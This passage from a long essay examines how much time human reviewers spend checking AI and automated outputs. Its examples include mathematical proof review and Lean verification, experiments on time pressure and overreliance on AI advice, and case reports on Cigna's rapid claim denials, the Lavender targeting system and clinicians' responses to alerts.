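For GPT-5 this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as doing everything by hand. Lijo quotes a range of 1.12 to 1.39, depending on how people deal with failures, and calculates a limit of 3.6 if every result were good enough. A newer model that succeeded 80% of the time would make the work 2.1 times as fast. Without any review, the factor would be about 90, close to the "roughly 100x" in OpenAI's announcement.

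Better models can raise the speed-up towards 3.6, but only a shorter review or none can raise it further. Halving the review time would raise the limit to almost 7. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many bad results reviewers would then miss, which these figures don't measure. The formula also assumes that a review of 109 minutes is always right, so it leaves out bad results that reviewers accept and good ones that someone redoes unnecessarily.

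### Checking scientific criticisms one at a time

An AI reviewer might shorten this work by pointing to possible faults, but someone then has to check whether they are real. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence.

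The scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, an average of 9.5 minutes per criticism or 5.7 hours per paper. Reading an average manuscript once at ordinary speed takes about 37 minutes, so they must have spent most of the time on something other than a first reading. They also knew what each criticism claimed, so they did not have to find the fault themselves.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three qualities, and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the AI reviewers may have left out weaker points that a human would include.

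About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But the AI reviewers repeated one another more than the humans did, with an overlap of 21% compared with 3%, so a second AI reviewer would add less than a second human reviewer of similar quality. The AI reviewers also tended to lose track of material spread across several files and to exaggerate minor issues.

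Nobody knew how many faults the papers contained, so the study can't report what share of them were caught. It can show that a criticism is correct, but a paper that receives few criticisms may still be wrong.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model, and the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. This suddenly increased the amount of expert-level work waiting for review. At 65 minutes each, the longest reading time in the 2018 eye-tracking study, one person would need about 780 hours to read them all once.

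OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Because steps can depend on each other across papers, a careful reader of either of those two could have approved every line and still been wrong about the result.

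Three withdrawals in a day do not give an error rate for the 722, because no one could have checked them all in that time. OSVerify, an AI system that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, examined 11 OpenAI preprints more closely and found nontrivial mistakes in all of them (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026). Each preprint was on a central problem in its field. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed.

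The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived revision, even though their proofs contained faulty steps. A reviewer should have rejected these papers if asked whether the proofs were correct as written, but approved them if asked whether the results were true. The second question takes longer to answer because someone has to repair the argument or find a way around the fault.

A proof can pass several AI reviews and still be wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript for which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. If each of the three reviews had an independent 50% chance of catching that error, all three would miss it only one time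 in eight. Reviewers with similar training may well have missed it for the same reason.

Human review takes a lot of work even for a few problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a test called First Proof, whose second round gave four AI systems ten problems and a 24-hour limit. The organisers sent each submission to two or three referees. One system skipped a problem, so there were 39 submissions and at least 78 referee reports.

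### What a machine check leaves to the reader

Mathematicians can have a computer check each step of a proof. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, an author states a theorem as code and writes a proof in which every step follows from explicit rules. If the code compiles, the proof establishes the statement in the code, unless it relies on extra assumptions or a bug in the checker. (Lean has had such a bug.) This removes the problem of compounding slips for a reader, because Lean checks the hundredth step as strictly as the first.

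Until recently, few authors wrote Lean code because it took so much work. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how mathematicians can now verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none.

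The reader still has to check whether the code states the theorem the paper announces. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false, yet Lean accepts it as properly written.

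Lean would not accept a proof of that statement, so someone would eventually notice this mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can pass every check while proving a weaker result than the one stated in the paper.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code contains no attempt to state the main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who relied only on the words "checked in Lean" would have approved the main theorem because of a check that did not cover it.

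The time needed to check a statement depends mostly on its definitions. The table uses the speed limit of 200 lines an hour from the code inspections, though dense mathematical definitions probably take longer.

| What a person would have to read | Lines of code | Time at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 | Less than a minute |
| Definitions for the classification of finite simple groups | 5,600 | 28 hours |
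| Statement of the Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 | More than 50 hours |
| Anthropic's full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 65,000 hours |

Machine checking lets a reader verify Fermat's Last Theorem by carefully reading two lines instead of reading for decades, as long as they trust Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked. Running the check took a lot of memory, and the blog's author could compile Anthropic's proof only after borrowing a machine with 500 gigabytes.

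The other two statements need definitions that the main library lacks. For the finite simple groups, the company Axiom used an AI-generated library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail.

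This is one reason to be cautious about producing formal mathematics as fast as AI can write it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a careless one could do lasting damage.

The most prominent recent case involved quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern account of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI produced a Lean proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee led by the physicist David Gross then examined the proof, and KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the committee's role. On 3 November the committee was comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones and hoped to finish very soon.

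By 25 November the committee had accepted the result, but it first had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. The first formal theorem had been slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

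Five specialists therefore took weeks, though perhaps not full-time, to review a proof whose steps a computer had already checked. Douglas and colleagues argue that groups like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period before releasing it, so that readers also learn what it does and does not establish. But they think the wider physics community should decide on any such delay. Until it does, they are releasing material as soon as they receive it, and they published the rest of OpenAI's material that day, marked as unassessed.

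## Experiments that limit the time for judging an AI recommendation

The physicists who examined the Yang–Mills proof knew what OpenAI claimed before they began, and they had weeks to test it. Most people who check an AI recommendation also see it before they form their own view, but they may have only seconds to find a reason to reject it.

### A head start for the recommendation

In the drift diffusion model, a visible recommendation can start the evidence total nearer the approval limit, as the rarity of targets does. When review time is fixed, this head start matters most at the beginning, when the reviewer has little evidence to weigh against it.

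The earlier reviewer has a fixed viewing time, a drift of 0.5 and noise of 1, and rejects a recommendation if the total ends above zero. If the total now starts at −1, its average after t seconds is 0.5t − 1 for wrong recommendations and −0.5t − 1 for correct ones.

| Time | d′ | Catch rate, no head start | Catch rate, head start | False-alarm rate, no head start | False-alarm rate, head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
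| 1 second | 1.0 | 69% | 31% | 31% | 7% |
| 2 seconds | 1.4 | 76% | 50% | 24% | 8% |
| 4 seconds | 2.0 | 84% | 69% | 16% | 7% |
| 9 seconds | 3.0 | 93% | 88% | 7% | 3% |

The head start does not affect sensitivity (d′), but it raises the criterion to 1 after one second and to only 0.33 after nine. Extra time therefore helps the reviewer catch errors both by raising d′ and by bringing the criterion back towards neutral.

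A reviewer can have good reason to start nearer approval. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a head start of 1 is exactly right for a reviewer who knows that 73% of the recommendations are correct. The head start does harm when the AI is less reliable than the reviewer believes.

### What fitted models show

In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) fitted models of this kind to people's decisions about advice. They showed 46 lay people X-rays with labels such as "AI: Fractured" and asked them to agree or disagree. In half the trials, the label supposedly came from other people. A prompt to hurry appeared after an unpredictable delay. Participants agreed with 82% of the correct labels and 26% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6.

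In the fitted model, one total builds up for agreeing and another for disagreeing, and the first to reach its limit decides the answer. The total for agreeing had a clearly shorter distance to cover only when the AI's label was wrong, at 2.8 units compared with 4.6 for disagreeing. When the label was correct, the two distances were almost equal. In a second experiment with another 46 people, the mistaken answer had the shorter distance in both cases, which was agreeing when the label was wrong and disagreeing when it was correct.

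A preference that forms before someone looks at the X-ray can't depend on whether the label is right. The shorter distances may therefore partly reflect quick mistakes rather than a readiness to agree. Participants also took 90 milliseconds longer over AI labels than over human ones in the first experiment, and 47 milliseconds longer in the second, so they were not especially quick to accept the AI's advice.

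*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes another such model, which Strickland and colleagues developed for people who use automated advice to judge whether aircraft will come too close to each other. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) fitted the drift diffusion model to 102 students' choices between asking an AI and asking a person for guidance. The starting point was close to neutral, but the students never saw a recommendation, so the result is weak evidence about whether a recommended answer gets a head start.

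### Ten to 25 seconds with a prediction on the screen

An early experiment directly tested whether more time helps people reject a wrong AI recommendation. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether school students had passed a class, showing them the AI's prediction and facts such as absences and past failures. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on sooner. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction so that participants had good reason to disagree.

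People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit. If that 10% is treated as a false-alarm rate, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.7 and the criterion fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, much as the head-start calculation implies. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the fitted trend is compatible with a rise of between 1.5 and 27 percentage points.

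The AI had also made seven mistakes of its own among the other 28 students. Even if every rejection in that group had been correct, people would have caught only about 40% of these mistakes, and they did not reject more often when they had more time. The extra seconds helped people catch errors that the researchers had made easy to doubt, but there is no sign that they helped with the AI's own mistakes.

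Rastogi and colleagues then tried giving people more time when the AI's confidence was lower. They divided 479 people into five groups, and each person judged 40 students. The AI now lacked three useful facts that the participants could see.

| Group | Time per student | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
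| Same time for every student | 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds if unsure, otherwise 10 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds if unsure, otherwise 10 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Two of these groups had 25 seconds for the cases in the third column. One saw the AI's prediction but was given no reason for the extra time, and the other saw no prediction. Seeing the wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, and having 25 seconds instead of 18 recovered only about one of those points. People did better when they also saw that the AI's confidence was low, but no group saw the confidence without the extra time, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the time helped.

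### Whether the recommendation comes first

A reviewer can also answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which participants followed a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and averaged 0.70. Each puzzle had a 60-second countdown to create time pressure, but participants could overrun it.

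In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, with or without the countdown. "Overreliance" is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations they followed.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation, no countdown | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No recommendation, countdown | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Recommendation first, no countdown | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
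| Recommendation first, countdown | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no countdown | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, countdown | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The countdown raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when people saw the recommendation before answering. The rise was smaller and less certain when they answered first. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, overreliance on recommendations shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. Each person in that experiment worked both with and without the countdown, and people kept hurrying after it was removed.

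Scores fell by only three points in the main experiment because flawed recommendations made up 40% of the total, and half of those still earned half a point. With an 18-point rise in overreliance, people accepted about seven more flawed recommendations per 100 puzzles. But they finished puzzles almost twice as fast, and their points per minute rose from about 0.6 to 1.1. Someone who cares mainly about output could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it would be a bad one if a single wrong medicine could kill a patient.

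Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people rejected the best recommendations, so we can't tell a loss of sensitivity from a shift in criterion in the results. They found that people who relied heavily on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 70% when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation and 55% when they saw the recommendation first.

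When people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, an organisation can limit the time for their first answer, their final decision, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. One explanation is that people who have already answered start from their own answer and need time to change it. If so, hurrying people favours whichever answer came first, and a rushed final decision could make them reject good advice.

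### Two seconds with a pair of faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used much more reliable advice in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 lay people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. They could change their minds without seeing the faces again.

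People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second view and on 14.8% after a ten-second view. Their final accuracy was 77.6% and 79.8% respectively, well below the system's in both cases. The published figures imply that people who disagreed with the system switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong. They had little besides their memory of the faces and their own confidence to help them decide.

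Time pressure did not clearly make people accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44% from its initial level with two seconds of viewing time, and by 31% with ten. But each person saw only two errors at each viewing time, and the difference could be chance.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an aid that was right 85% of the time made people more willing to report a target, while time pressure made them less willing. People under time pressure did not rely on the aid more than others did. The task was fairly easy, and people were more accurate without the aid, so they had little reason to rely on it.

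### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

An organisation can prevent the AI's recommendation from influencing a reviewer by not showing it. Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by recombining unaided judgements from their ten datasets.

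The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. If a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, its accuracy is

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

With h at 70% and m at 80%, the tie-breaker procedure is 82.6% accurate. Suppose the same person instead sees the AI's advice and responds to disagreement as people in the datasets did, adopting correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Accuracy is then 75.4%, lower than the 80% from always following the AI. To match the tie-breaker procedure, this person would need a d′ of about 0.9 for telling correct advice from wrong, even with the best possible criterion, whereas people in the datasets had a d′ of about 0.4.

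This gain required the second person to judge between about 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and about a third on average. That is roughly seven extra judgements for each additional correct decision, or nearly four minutes if each judgement takes 30 seconds. The procedure is more worthwhile when the tie-breaker is skilled. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants, the first person would have done slightly better with ordinary AI advice.

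The procedure was more accurate overall than people with advice, but when the AI was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often. If the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tie-breaker rejected that answer only 47% of the time, because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. The procedure's overall accuracy was higher because the AI was right 77% of the time, and a tie-breaker usually confirmed a correct answer that an advised person would have resisted.

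Neither arrangement deals well with a mistake that the first person and the AI share. Under the tie-breaker procedure, a second person never sees such a case. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI-assisted pathology, raises the concern that a wrong AI output can confirm a specialist's wrong opinion, and that time pressure may make this more likely.

### Explanations shown to people and to language models

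In four of Berger and colleagues' datasets, some people received the advice with an explanation, which might help a reviewer use a short time better by pointing to the evidence that matters. The 16 variants of explanation did not consistently help people distinguish good advice from bad, and the tie-breaker procedure still did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

Benk and Miller also tested human participants and found that an explanation mainly affected their criterion for declaring a theme present. Compared with no AI help, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19 standard deviations, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity, but their criterion shifted too.

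Whether information helps people judge a recommendation may depend on its type. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which people chose between an automated system's preferred plan and an alternative. According to its full title, transparency about the advice made people's use of it more accurate, but information about the system's confidence did not. Rastogi and colleagues' participants benefited when they saw the AI's confidence, but they also had extra time.

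Chen and colleagues tested only language models as reviewers, and the models rejected more often when accounts of the work were longer. About 60% of the false alarms included the objection that the restaurant in a customer review could not be identified. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name eliminated that objection and cut Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. The remaining false alarms still increased with the length of the account.

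A detailed account helps people catch slightly more errors but also leads to more false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of wrong and sound recommendations, it is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful, assuming the same error rates.

These results don't show that people and language models respond to explanations in opposite ways, because the tasks were different and no people judged the restaurant recommendations. Also, a lower criterion in Benk and Miller's study meant declaring a theme present on less evidence, which is different from accepting whatever the AI recommended.

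### When most recommendations are right

AI errors were common in most of these experiments. The AI was wrong for 42% of the students in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, and 40% of the recommendations in the alien puzzles were wrong or second-best. A deployed system may be wrong in only 1% of cases, and a sensible reviewer would then trust its recommendations much more before checking them. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, as the luggage and mammogram studies found.

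In the earlier calculation, when 73% of recommendations are correct, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones after two seconds. When 99% are correct, the appropriate head start grows from 1 to 4.6. The reviewer then catches only about 0.5% of the wrong ones after two seconds and needs 9.2 seconds to catch half. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the head start at 99% should be smaller, and 3.2 seconds are enough to catch half. A time limit that works in an experiment with frequent errors may therefore be too short for the same task at work.

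The experiments also differ greatly from office work. Judgements took from a few seconds to a little over a minute, and the participants who matched faces, solved alien puzzles and predicted students' results were lay people. Berger and colleagues' datasets include dermatologists and doctors who perform colonoscopies, but that analysis did not compare time limits. A loan officer with a 40-page file has more to read than any of these participants, and more knowledge with which to doubt a recommendation.

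Testing professionals at a realistic error rate would take a lot of their time. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, researchers would need 10,000 reviews for each time limit to observe 100 wrong recommendations, or about 83 hours of work at 30 seconds per review.

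## Records and case reports of reviews that last seconds

Organisations that use automated decisions hold records of more reviews than any experiment could collect. These records can show how long reviewers took or how often they rejected a proposal, but few show which proposals were wrong.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal company documents and interviews with former staff.

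The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After a patient has had a test, software compares the test code with the diagnosis code. If Cigna's list allows that test for that diagnosis, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor with a proposal to deny it. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

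One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test had been necessary. A doctor who saw only the two codes could not have determined this, however long the review lasted.

Cost helps explain why the reviews were so short. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had until then paid for without review. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. An ordinary review would have cost more than it saved.

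### What an average of 1.2 seconds measures

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. As in the fast-guess example, the average does not show how the doctors divided their time. A doctor who spends a minute on a batch of 50 claims averages 1.2 seconds per claim, whether they skim the whole list or study one claim and ignore the other 49. At the pace the former doctor described, the average would be 0.2 seconds.

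The average limits how many claims can have had a long review. At most 2% can have had a minute or more, because a minute on one claim in fifty would use all the review time. By the same reasoning, at most 12% can have had ten seconds or more.

The number of denials also limits how long each review could have taken. According to the internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even working 40 hours a week on nothing else, that doctor could have spent an average of only about ten seconds on each claim. This calculation doesn't use the 1.2-second figure, but it assumes the spreadsheet is accurate. Two other doctors denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months early that year, so the 1.2-second average may mostly reflect how a few people worked.

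### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said that most claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Patients have already been treated by the time PxDx is used, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim.

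Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna told the court that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate, but did not give another figure. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

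If the policy settles a case, a few seconds may be enough to apply it. But the software has already compared the codes, so a doctor who repeats the comparison adds little except a check for software faults.

Appeals are unlikely to show how often the denials were wrong. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave 95% of denials without a second review.

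In an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them argue that Cigna's use of PxDx breached its duty to its members and violated California's unfair competition law. Three of the six patients could not bring these claims because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases. A court generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage, so the court has not decided whether the 1.2-second figure is correct.

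By August 2026 only two of the six were still pursuing the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed to file their arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the case can go ahead as a class action. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

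### Four minutes for a request made in advance

Cigna's doctors also review prior authorisation requests, deciding whether to cover expensive treatment before a patient has it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes monthly dashboards that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for these requests. Four minutes is 200 times the PxDx average, but only long enough to read about two pages.

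Cigna said the handle time was the average its doctors took. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there until 2022, said it was the maximum they should take. Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce 87% of the doctors' productivity scores by multiplying the number of cases by the handle times and dividing by the hours worked. In 2020 Cigna told Day to reach a score of at least 70% or risk dismissal. By that formula, a doctor who scored 70% and handled only prior authorisations would have had about 5.7 minutes for each. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate and that the reporters' copy of the dashboard contained errors, which it did not specify.

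Day reviewed cases that nurses had recommended denying or were unsure about, and found mistakes in the nurses' files. One nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, although the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. Catching such a mistake requires comparing the nurse's summary with the medical record.

Day and another former doctor said accepting a nurse's recommendation to deny was the fastest option, because the nurse had already written the explanation. Colleagues called this "click and close". Cigna said it did not know the term and would not tolerate the practice. It also said denials take longer than approvals because they need a deeper review. Day asked managers how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions, but never got an answer. Without that information, the dashboard can show that Day was slower than most colleagues, but not whether the extra time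 prevented more mistakes.

### Twenty seconds on a proposed target

*Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), they used that time to make sure the marked person was male.

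The army disputed the account of human involvement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army says the system's output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions. That could be true even if the decisions took 20 seconds. The testimony is evidence that at least one officer worked this way, but it can't show how many others did.

Twenty seconds may well be long enough to tell whether someone is a man. The reported error rate was 10%, so suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and that ten of those 100 are women. If the officer rejects every woman and approves every man, the error rate among approved targets falls from 10% to 9.1%. The catch rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is zero (assuming that none of the militants are women), so the review passes the test for added information.

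However, the review adds no information about which of the men are militants. The officer approves all 990, including the 90 who are not militants. A longer review would help those 90 only if the officer used the time to examine the evidence that they were militants. According to Abraham, the army did not require officers to examine it.

### How long clinicians look at alerts

Hospital software can record exactly when a warning opens and closes. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,226,644 pop-up alerts that clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics had to answer before they could continue. Its data did not include drug-interaction alerts, which *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) timed over three years elsewhere. In both studies, each alert contained a proposed change or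 check, which the clinician could accept or override.

| Type of alert | Number of alerts | Median time open |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data, hospital patients | 26,126 a month | 2.1 seconds |
| Forgotten action, hospital patients | 17,812 a month | 2.2 seconds |
| Patient safety, hospital patients | 2,342 a month | 5.2 seconds |
| All types, clinic patients | 19,052 a month | 3.6 seconds |
| Drug interactions (McDaniel and colleagues) | 25,965 in three years | 8 seconds |

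Two seconds is about enough time to read "Allergies have not been verified during this encounter," but far too little to read a 36-word alert about a missing dosing weight. A clinician who has seen the longer alert many times may recognise it without reading it. When Duke introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median time clinicians spent on it fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 in the third, and stayed there. They may have learned what the alert meant or stopped paying attention to it, and the times alone don't show which.

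Some reviews also take much longer than the median, which raises the average. Clinicians at Duke spent 3,524 minutes a month on 53,103 alerts about hospital patients, an average of 4.0 seconds each, although the median was 2.4. If the times at Cigna were skewed similarly, the typical denial took less than the average of 1.2 seconds. The longest drug-interaction alert stayed open for 4,913 seconds, or 82 minutes, presumably because someone had walked away. Elias and colleagues excluded times over ten minutes for this reason.

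How a clinician must respond to an alert also affects how long it stays open. For hospital patients, alerts that clinicians could dismiss with a click stayed open for little more than two seconds, while those that required typing or choosing a reason from a menu stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds. Clinicians spend some of the extra time typing, so it does not necessarily mean more thought. Elias and colleagues could not determine whether longer viewing led to better care.

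### What happens before and after the click

The time an alert is open can be much shorter than the time a doctor spends on the problem. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that did not interrupt the doctor's work. Doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 34% of cases. The other alerts stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. But in the five minutes after opening an alert, doctors spent a median of 64 seconds on that patient, including time in the record.

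A doctor may also have done the relevant thinking before the alert appeared. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, hospital doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings. For about a quarter of the overrides, they said the patient had already tolerated the drug combination, which a doctor who knows the patient can recall in a second. For another 60%, they said they would follow part of the advice by monitoring the patient or adjusting the dose as recommended. They gave no reason for 13%. The reasons are self-reported, and it is not clear how often the doctors did what they said they would.

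Accepting an alert is not always a final decision either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure medication for people with kidney disease. When doctors accepted the order that the software had already ticked, they signed it only about a third of the time, so counting clicks on the alert would overstate how many prescriptions they signed.

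Computer users can also respond appropriately to a browser warning without reading the explanation, because leaving the page at once follows the advice. For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt observed over 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People ignored a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, a later redesign of a Chrome warning, with a red lock and a yellow background, raised the share of people who followed it from 37% to 61%.

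### Override rates in public services

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to government figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Accounts of the scheme attribute the low rate to a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

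In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. According to press reports, staff departed from its rating in 3.2% of cases.

Neither rate shows how long the officials spent on a case, and both depend partly on how often the software was wrong.

### What each record can establish about one review

| Kind of record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
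|---|---|---|
| Leaked spreadsheet (Cigna) | The most time an average case can have had | How the reviewer divided that time, and whether the copy is accurate |
| Anonymous testimony (Lavender) | What one reviewer looked at and ignored | Whether others worked the same way |
| System log (hospital alerts) | How long one particular alert was open | Whether anyone read it, and what they already knew |
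| Official statistics (Poland) | How often reviewers changed the result | Whether any particular decision had a real check |

Of these sources, only a log times an individual review, and it can show that the reviewer did not read a long text on that screen. Testimony is less precise about time, but it can show what the reviewer was checking, which matters more than the duration when the necessary evidence was never on the screen.

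Van Terheyden's case is well documented, but the records don't show how long the review of his claim took. An independent reviewer found the denial wrong, and the spreadsheet shows that the doctor who signed it denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. That volume makes a long review unlikely, but this one could have taken a fifth of a second or a minute.

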